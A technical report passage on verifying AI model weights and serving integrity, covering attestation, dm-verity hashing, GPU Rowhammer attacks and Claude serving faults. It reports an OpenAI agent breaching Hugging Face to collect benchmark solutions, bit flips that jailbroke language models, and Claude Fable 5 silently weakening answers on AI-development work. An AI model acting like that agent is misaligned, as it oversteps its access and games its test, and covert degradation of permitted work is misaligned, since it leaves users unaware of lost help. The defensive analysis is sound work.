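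A longer technical report followed later in July. Axios quotes its finding that the only customer assets the attacker accessed were ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions in five datasets. Later accounts differ in how firmly they rule out tampering with the models. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Elastic, a security software company, again reports "no evidence of tampering". An operator deciding whether to check its models should rely on the weaker wording.

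The evidence behind it is substantial. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, with the help of an AI model that it ran on its own machines, and brought in outside forensic specialists. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised commits, packages, container images or changes to its automated workflows, and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. The same article points out that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't show that the attacker lacked the access to make one. OpenAI (2026) said that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were helping to validate its account of what its models had done in both companies' networks.

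Tampering with models therefore seems unlikely. It also doesn't fit the attacker's aim, since the five datasets held material related to its test. But all this evidence comes from the companies involved and their advisers. The July disclosure advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but it gave them no way to check a model.

An operator with a digest from before the attack could download the model again and compare digests, without relying on anyone's account of what the attacker had reached. An operator without a recorded digest might still have an old copy of the files on a server or in a backup to compare against. An operator with neither could compare its download with a copy that another organisation had made earlier, which gives some assurance if the two copies have separate histories.

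The developer's signature would have helped operators who had kept no records. CoSAI argues that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is true only if the developer signed the model with a key that the hub doesn't hold, and the operator verifies the signature for a specified version and knows from another source who the signer should be.

Sigstore has suggested that hubs could sign models that arrive unsigned. These signatures would cover many more models and make it possible to detect later changes on a mirror site or in an operator's storage. They would be much weaker against an attack like this one, in which the intruder was collecting the hub's credentials. If the hub's signing identity were among them, the intruder could sign altered models as the hub. The hub could search Sigstore's log for signatures it hadn't made, but its users would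 have to wait for the result.

The operator also has to work out which replicas to check. A replica that downloaded its model before the attack and kept running was not exposed, but one that started during that weekend or afterwards may have fetched new files. With a record of each download's time, commit and digest, the operator could narrow the search to a few replicas and see within minutes whether all of them had received the approved files.

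### Models that clients never download

Clients of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, cannot run any of these checks because they never receive the model's files. They rely on the laboratory to check the files whenever a replica starts. CoSAI's guidance is a recommendation and does not describe what its members do. An Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee, but this is not evidence that Anthropic verifies a signature each time it loads Claude. NVIDIA's instructions are for customers who run the models themselves.

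Without releasing its weights, a laboratory could say whether it compares each replica's files with a signed manifest, how soon before loading it does this, and what happens when the comparison fails. It could also publish the manifest's digest for each model version. A client couldn't recompute the digest, but an outside auditor with access to the servers could. The laboratory then couldn't change the files behind that version without publishing a new digest or failing the next audit.

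## Tinfoil's Modelwrap and attestation of the weights a server reads

Tinfoil hosts open models and lets its clients remotely check which files a running server reads. It runs each model in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the host's administrators. Attestation, the processor's signed statement about the software the enclave started with, doesn't by itself cover the weights, because the server reads them after the enclave starts. Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap packages a model so that attestation covers the weights too.

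### What the hardware measures at launch

As an enclave starts, the hardware computes digests, called measurements, of the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the start-up settings. It signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and a remote party compares them with the values expected for a published release. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that modern server processors can put an entire virtual machine inside an enclave and encrypt its memory. Recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the chips that run the model.

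The measurements describe the state at launch, before an inference server such as vLLM starts and reads the weights from a disk. Tinfoil (2026) points out that a basic attestation report omits this step. A dishonest host could start the published software, obtain a valid report, and attach a disk that holds a cheaper model.

Checking a signature once before loading helps only if nobody can change the disk afterwards. Tinfoil's design accounts for a malicious hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host and controls their disks. The hardware measures a short hash of the weights, together with the code that checks them against this hash on every read. Tinfoil could have put the weights themselves inside the virtual machine's image, which the hardware measures, but it would then have needed a separate large image for every model.

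### From a commit to a root hash

Modelwrap downloads a Hugging Face model at a specified commit, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and puts them into a standard layout, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes. It then writes them into a disk image in EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem. The image holds the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights, so the later checks cover all of them.

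Next, Modelwrap computes a hash tree over the image. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single root hash remains. Changing any byte of the image changes the root hash.

Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, the settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware measures the command line too, so the signed report commits the enclave to specific weights before it reads them.

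dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, enforces the commitment. When vLLM reads data, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the root hash from the command line. If the two match, vLLM gets the data; otherwise it gets a read error and can't load the model. vLLM needs no changes to work with dm-verity, which Android phones have used to check their system software since 2013.

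The host supplies the disk, so the enclave can't rely on any description of the image that the disk contains. According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the enclave ignores the image's header and instead uses a hash algorithm and block sizes that are constants in its code, and a data length from the attested settings.

### The arithmetic for a 140-gigabyte model

A model of 140 gigabytes fills 140 × 10⁹ / 4,096 blocks, or about 34 million. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one 4,096-byte block of the tree has room for 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. Each level of the tree is therefore 128 times smaller than the one below it:

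| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Hash level 1 | 267,029 |
| Hash level 2 | 2,087 |
| Hash level 3 | 17 |
| Hash level 4 | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. The four levels together add about 1.1 gigabytes. As a fraction of the model, that is

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%,

which agrees with the overhead that Tinfoil measured. Its description of the tree mentions hashing "pairs", which would take 26 levels, but the software uses 128 hashes per block.

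To check one data block from scratch, dm-verity computes five hashes, one for the data and one at each level. An attacker who alters a data block also has to alter its hash at level 1, which changes the hash of that level 1 block, and so on up to the root. The root hash is in the measured settings, so the attacker can't change it without changing the attestation report. A plain list of all 34 million hashes would need nearly as much storage as the tree, but the server would have to read and verify the whole list before it could trust any entry.

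### Tinfoil's benchmarks

The only performance figures come from Tinfoil itself. Packaging took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 megabytes), about 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 gigabytes) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 gigabytes). The operator packages each version of a model only once.

Verification slows loading every time a replica starts. With a fast solid-state disk and nothing already in memory, reading the files took roughly 80% longer with verification, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. As with signature checks, the delay matters most when a service is adding replicas. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by about 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no more work and the model answers at full speed.

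### How a client checks the result

Before it sends any data, Tinfoil's client software checks the orchestrator, a server in its own enclave that routes requests to the models. According to Tinfoil, the software verifies the orchestrator's attestation report, downloads the signed measurements published for that release and compares the two. It then opens an encrypted connection and checks that the connection's public key matches the fingerprint in the report. Without this check, an impostor could pass on a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

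The orchestrator checks the inference server's enclave in the same way. The client doesn't repeat this check, so it relies on the orchestrator's code to do it properly and to send each request to the right model. That code is open source and attested, but somebody has to read it before its attestation counts as evidence about the model.

A successful check ties the connection to a published release. To identify the weights, the client reads the release's configuration file, which contains their Hugging Face commit and root hash. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains how anyone can check that the two match by running Modelwrap on the same commit and comparing the resulting root hash with the published one. The rebuild must use the same pack schema, a numbered specification of the file layout, because a different layout of the same files would give a different hash. For the same reason, Modelwrap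 normally runs in a container with fixed versions of its packing tools.

Few clients will download 554 gigabytes to check one model. One organisation could do it and publish the result, and other clients could then compare hashes.

A client can't rebuild a private model, but it can check whether the root hash matches last month's. A match shows that the weights haven't changed, but the client still can't tell where the weights came from or whether they match the version that the provider evaluated. If a laboratory published the root hash of each version, clients could confirm which version a server was running while the weights stayed secret.

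The owner of a private model may also want to hide it from the host. Modelwrap can encrypt the package, and the owner releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. NVIDIA proposes a similar design for companies that want to run another company's proprietary model on their own machines.

Updating the weights requires a new release with a new commit and root hash, and Tinfoil pins the weights to a public log, so clients have a record of changes that they don't have to request from the host. A client that keeps the attestation evidence from its connections could later work out which release it used on a given day.

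### What the client still has to trust

The signed report can be trusted only if the chip that produced it is secure, because an attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can produce a report for any software. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that attacks through side channels (such as timing) or deep physical access to the hardware remain possible. It adds that some low-level firmware is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect it, although attestation can confirm its version.

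Attestation also identifies the serving software, but it doesn't show that the software works correctly. A bug in that software can produce bad answers from intact weights, as happened with Claude in August and September 2025. The configuration can matter as much as the code. For example, a host could set a shorter context window, which is the amount of text the model can consider at once. The attestation report covers the configuration, but the client has to read the configuration to notice such a setting.

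Modelwrap accepts whatever the chosen commit contains, even if the commit comes from a stranger who has taken over the author's account name. The operator should therefore check the developer's signature, if there is one, before packaging the model.

### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

Cohere, which develops and hosts models for businesses, offers a comparable service in beta called Model Vault Encrypted. Each customer gets dedicated machines and sends its requests through a proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what the proxy does before it sends a request.

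The proxy first fetches the vault's public encryption key together with the attestation evidence. On machines with AMD processors, the proxy examines the evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token, and the proxy checks the token's signature.

The proxy then checks that the measurements match an approved policy, that the encryption key belongs to the attested environment, and that nobody has replayed old evidence. To prevent replay, AMD evidence must include a new random number from the proxy, while Intel tokens expire after a few minutes. If any check fails, the proxy doesn't send the request.

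Customers can also click a green shield in Cohere's app to see the attestation details. Cohere warns that this display doesn't prove anything about a particular request, because nothing connects the details to the customer's own connection. The app could correctly describe one machine while another answered the request. The proxy rules this out by encrypting each request to the attested key. As Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains, only attested environments hold the matching private key, so if a load balancer sent the request elsewhere, the recipient couldn't read it.

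Every response also comes with an attestation certificate for the environment that produced it. A customer who stores each certificate with its response can check months later which environment answered which request. These records are much better than screenshots of the app for tracing a substitution.

### Whether Cohere's measurements include the weights

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the "vault image, model, or configuration" changes the attestation measurements. But the detailed list in *Verifying Your Deployment* covers the boot chain, kernel, root file system, container policy and GPU firmware, and has no entry for weights. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes a read-only system image that the enclave verifies at start-up, but it does not mention weights either.

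The claim and the list are compatible if Cohere stores the weights in the root file system, or in a container image that the policy identifies by its digest. If the server fetches the weights from separate storage after it starts, the measurements cover them only if a measured setting contains their hash, as with Modelwrap. Cohere doesn't document which arrangement it uses. A customer should therefore treat coverage of the weights as the company's claim, and ask which measured value would change if somebody altered them.

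An engineer could investigate this independently, since Cohere publishes its policies and describes the vault's code as open source and reproducible. For the open models listed in Cohere's *Supported Models*, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the engineer could also compare the files with the developer's originals. For Cohere's proprietary models, an outsider could at most establish that the weights hadn't changed.

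The engineer should also check whether a policy accepts more than one workload. If it does, a pass shows only that the vault is running one of them. Cohere's releases list the measurements of each approved workload, so the customer would then need to compare the vault's measurements with those for the model it ordered.

### Changes to the weights in GPU memory

After the server loads the weights, it works from a copy in GPU memory, where dm-verity can't check them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one user of a shared GPU can alter another user's weights in that memory.

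The attack used an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing one row very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers had known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade, but this was the first demonstration on a discrete GPU, which has its own memory.

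The experiment used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to occupy a vulnerable memory location. The victim ran five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The most damaging flips reduced the models' average accuracy from about 71% to less than 0.1%, and the most accurate model fell from 80% to 0.02%.

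A single bit can do this because a 16-bit floating-point number uses five of its bits as an exponent. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that use it. Two other flips, which changed less significant bits, had almost no effect. The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each model and flip, though one of the damaging flips took only eight attempts on average to cause a near-total loss of accuracy.

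The attacker has to run its own programs on the GPU, so a client that only sends prompts can't carry out this attack. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which Cohere's vaults use, assigns the entire GPU to one virtual machine, which prevents the sharing the experiment relied on. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory. They caution that the A100's built-in error correction could have hidden some flips and other attack patterns might succeed.

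In *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the same University of Toronto group did comparable damage without changing the weights. They flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may use, which gave the attacker's program access to all of the GPU's memory. They then changed one instruction in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, but a hash of the weights would still have been correct.

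An operator would probably notice a model that gets everything wrong, but a more selective attack could be harder to spot. *GPUBreach* cites earlier work in which GPU bit flips jailbroke language models, bypassing their safety training.

### Error correction and repeated hashing

The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that the hardware can use to repair mistakes. On these workstation cards, researchers believe that one byte of error-correcting code protects each 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but with three or more it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. *GPUHammer* reports that error correction on the A6000 takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that offered such cards with error correction off by default.

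Error correction stopped both of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it in 2025, but it is no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 experiment. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat error correction. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset. The researchers also gained full control of the machine, partly because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error.

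The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained control of four types of card with error correction on, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three were in cloud machines where the researchers couldn't turn error correction on. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its security contacts on 25 August that NVIDIA had updated its guidance. Operators of these cards should still leave error correction on, since it stops the weaker attacks and reports many of the errors it can't repair. However, they shouldn't share a card with users they don't trust.

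None of these experiments produced flips on a server GPU like the H100 in Cohere's vaults, but the evidence that the H100 is safe is limited. *GPUHammer* notes that laboratory tests had already produced Rowhammer flips in an older generation of the type of memory the H100 uses, and *GPUBreach* mentions a warning from NVIDIA that several GPU generations may be affected.

Operators can also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. *GPUHammer* lists checksums among the defences that other researchers have proposed. Modelwrap's root hash won't work here, because it describes a disk image and the server may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them. The operator therefore has to compute a reference hash just after loading and store it outside the GPU.

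Repeated hashing finds a change only after it has happened, but it narrows the search for affected clients. If a replica passes at 10:00 and fails at 10:10, the operator needs to examine only the answers that replica gave in those ten minutes. This assumes that the attacker can't defeat the check. An attacker with the access shown in *GPUBreach* could alter the hashing program in GPU memory, or restore the original weights before each check.

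Restarting a replica reloads its weights through dm-verity and also replaces the code in GPU memory. The operator should hash the old weights before each restart, because reloading removes both any fault and the evidence of it.

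## Claude's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes them in more detail than hosts usually publish.

In April 2024, when some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a reply that the developer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Clinton's argument depends on the servers and software being identical, as well as on the file being unchanged. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and not all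 of its servers had the same configuration.

### What went wrong

| Fault | Began | Models | Platforms | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI | New routing from 4 September, complete by 16 September (Bedrock by 18 September) |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API (TPUs) | Rollback on 2 September |
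| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Claude API (TPUs) | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for the upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the division of requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Anthropic reports that the answers were worse but doesn't explain why or say whether those servers held the same weights as the others.

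The corrupted output came from a bad configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

Engineers exposed the compiler bug while repairing something else. Claude computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random. To prevent absurd choices, it picks only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them to reach a total probability such as 0.99. Ranking the tokens is slow because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. It finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, where errors hardly matter.

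In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround and later found a cause. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit. Two steps could then rank different tokens first, and the most probable token dropped out.

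In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together).

Losing one token can change an answer a great deal. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.90, the next has 0.06, and all the others together have 0.04. If the first one drops out, the model can't pick the token it should have picked 90% of the time, and the chance of the second rises from 6% to 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%.

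Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. Users' complaints about Opus 3 also matched the bug, so engineers rolled that model back as well. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled it back as a precaution. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact ranking, which had become fast enough to use. This repair slightly changed which tokens the model may pick near the threshold, and Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

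### How many requests and how many users

Anthropic published exposure figures only for the routing error. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

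The share of users is much higher mainly because each user sends many requests. As in the earlier example of one wrong replica among four, the chance of at least one bad answer grows with every request. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests, which a programmer can easily send in a few days. If each request has a 16% chance, it reaches about 29% after two requests.

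Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, so requests were not independent. Once a server had answered one message, the follow-up messages in the conversation were likely to go to the same server. Stickiness doesn't change the total number of bad answers, but it changes who gets them. Take 1,000 users who each send 45 requests in one conversation, with 0.8% of all requests going to the wrong servers:

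- If the router picks a server afresh for every request, about 300 users get a bad answer, and most of them get only one.
- If every conversation stays on the server where it started, 8 users get 45 bad answers each, and the other 992 get none.

Both cases produce 360 misrouted requests. Claude Code's users fell somewhere between the two, and over a month most of them would have started many conversations, each with a new chance of landing on the wrong server. The 30% therefore includes both people who got a single bad reply and people who spent an afternoon with a degraded model. Anthropic hasn't published how many people were in each group, which would be a better measure of the harm.

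The platform figures matter for tracing which clients a fault reached. If an inventory listed a client under "Sonnet 4" without the platform, a Vertex AI customer would appear to have had the same exposure as a customer of Anthropic's own API.

Clients also had trouble finding out which dates to examine. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing error had lasted from 5 August to 4 September and that a fix was in place. According to the postmortem, Anthropic didn't finish rolling out the fix to its own platform until 16 September. A client that relied on the status page could have left up to twelve affected days unexamined.

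The dates for Opus 4 conflict as well. The postmortem says its corrupted output ended on 28 August, but an earlier notice, copied by the monitoring site IsDown in *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), shows that Anthropic was still rolling Opus 4 back on the afternoon of 29 August. According to that notice, the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, as Willison calculated in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, and was caused by a new release of the serving software. The notice didn't state what share of requests was affected, so a client could only assume that any answer from those hours might be bad.

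### Which checks could have revealed the faults

Checking a digest of the weight files would not have revealed any of these faults. The corrupted output and the compiler bug arose in the configuration and software that use the weights, so the files would still have matched their digests. The check would also have missed the misrouted requests, even if the long-context servers held different weights, because each server would still have had the files intended for it.

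The operator could have found the routing error on the first day by counting the short requests that arrived at long-context servers. The router has the length of each request and the group of servers that receives it. The count should be zero, but it would have risen to 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic on 5 August and jumped within hours of the load-balancing change on 29 August. The operator would first have to write down which servers may answer which requests, because otherwise sending short requests to idle long-context servers looks like normal load balancing.

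Comparing each server's configuration with the approved one is less conclusive. It would catch a server that somebody had altered by hand, but Anthropic deployed the bad TPU configuration itself. If it did so through its normal release process, as seems likely, the approved record would have contained the same mistake. The comparison would still have shown which servers changed and when. Anthropic's engineers needed that information because they had no clear way to connect users' complaints to recent changes.

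To find out whether a change is harmful, the operator has to examine what the server computes. One way is to run the same input through a slower implementation that engineers trust. The code that reproduced Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, automate this comparison for open models. They use Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference and compare the two programs' intermediate results, component by component. Small differences are normal in low-precision arithmetic, so they compute an error ratio

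*R* = ‖*X*ₜ − *Y*‖ / (‖*X*ᵣ − *Y*‖ + ε),

where *X*ₜ is the result from the software under test, *X*ᵣ is the reference's result at the same low precision, *Y* is the reference's result at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the tested software is about as inaccurate as low precision alone would make it. The fault probably lies in the first component after which the ratio rises and stays high. On known faults, the system's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time. It concentrates on the model's own calculations, though, and leaves unmatched any component that exists in only one of the programs, so it could miss a bug in how a server picks tokens. For that step, a method in *DiFR* (2025) compares output tokens under a shared random seed.

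Gu and colleagues also show that faults of this kind are common. They collected 90 errors from the public records of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, in which output got worse but the software kept answering without warning. Of the errors developers had resolved, about 31% came from the serving program's general code, 26% from its implementation of the model, 24% from low-level code for the chip, and 19% from numerical precision alone. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a reasoning benchmark in vLLM, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong place.

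Ordinary monitoring doesn't help much, because it tracks error codes and response times. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure "silent" if the server reports success and passes every health check but returns a bad answer. They work for a company in this business and document only two silent failures, but all three of Anthropic's faults fit their definition.

### Why detection took weeks

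Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after the error began.

Anthropic first blames its evaluations. It normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries each change on a small group of users, but these checks missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A coding task may still end with working code after one bad token, so a benchmark that scores only the final result counts it as a success. Scores also vary from run to run, which can hide a small decline, and a fault that affects one request in 125 may not appear in a short test.

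Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits are good for users, but they kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed in order to reproduce the faults.

The complaints were confusing because, from 25 August, Anthropic had several faults at once, with different symptoms on different models and hardware. Because of sticky routing, one user could have constant trouble while a colleague had none. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately suspect the load-balancing change, because it was routine.

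Anthropic promised to use evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and build tools for investigating reports without weakening users' privacy. The continuous tests address the routing error most directly, because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router sends other people's requests elsewhere.

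Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought that Anthropic relied too much on evaluations and noted that unit tests, small automatic tests of single pieces of code, seemed to be missing. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to notice that they were wrong. Hearn's criticism is reasonable, since an exact comparison takes less compute than a benchmark and has no noise. But whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. A test of the ranking step alone could have missed it, so the test would have to run the complete sampling code with production batch sizes.

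*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that, after complaints about OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the autumn of 2025, the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware it used. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. The team also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had answered it. This avoids much of the privacy problem, because the user chooses to send the conversation, but it finds only the faults that users notice.

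The Codex team also found a bug in token selection that made the model switch languages mid-answer, much as Claude had done. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large cause for the complaints, and it didn't say how much worse the older machines were.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the detailed account of the compiler bug makes an accident by far the most likely explanation for the faults. The 2025 misrouting was therefore different from Anthropic's later decision to have another model answer some requests for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic now tells its API customers that if a model with a fixed ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change in the serving infrastructure.

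### The Claude Code report of April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in the spring of 2026, but this time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software that sends requests to the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building similar programs) and Claude Cowork, but not clients that called the API directly.

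On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Users had complained that long thinking made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly weaker results in much less time. Anthropic announced the change inside the program. Many users found the answers worse, but most stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

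On 26 March, Anthropic made a cost-saving change to Claude Code that contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test before Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

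On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, overlapping changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline, and users noticed it before the evaluations detected it. Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations seven months earlier, but the set it ran on the new instruction was too narrow to show the drop. Its staff often used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the caching bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more employees to use the public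 build, and it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the instructions.

The remedy of continuously testing production servers would not have caught the faults of March and April if the tests called the API with their own settings, because the model was responding correctly to the requests it received. To catch the caching bug, a test would have had to use the released version of Claude Code, leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it. Anthropic didn't need a test to discover the loss from the change in effort, because it had measured that loss beforehand, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

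Outsiders also had better evidence in 2026. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions the model takes through other software. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely.

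Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models were not to blame. A log of model names and digests would therefore have shown nothing unusual. The evidence was in the requests, where the effort setting changed on 4 March and the command to delete old reasoning began to recur after 26 March. An organisation that logs both, and its Claude Code version, could find its affected sessions without waiting for Anthropic, which published no exposure figures for 2026.

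## Claude Fable 5 requests answered by another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It routes some Fable 5 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user when it does. This routing is deliberate, unlike in 2025, when Anthropic accidentally sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. At first, Fable 5 itself answered a small group of requests about AI development in a deliberately weakened form, and Anthropic did not tell those users. It apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

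Anthropic had approved both arrangements. But a client that doesn't know about a replacement can't judge whether it is good enough for the client's purpose, even if the operator has judged it good enough in general.

### Fallback and hidden limits

Fable 5 has different safeguards from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to vetted partners, but the same weights, so a digest of the weight files could not show which of the two had answered. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that separate AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When they detect one, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, expecting them to catch some harmless requests,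 and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently, including those about the systems used to train large models and the design of AI chips. According to the original system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead make the answers less useful by methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, or fine-tuning a small number of its parameters. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

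Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard's existence in the public card, but the card was 319 pages long. The launch announcement promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards" but described only the other three. Users could not tell from an answer whether Anthropic had weakened it.

Some accounts confused the two arrangements. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Fable 5 would silently default to a less capable model for AI developers, although the original card ruled out a change of model. The software vendor Hyrax claimed in a blog post, *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), that Claude Code had silently switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. That contradicts the launch announcement, which promised a notice for every such switch.

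### Anthropic's reasons

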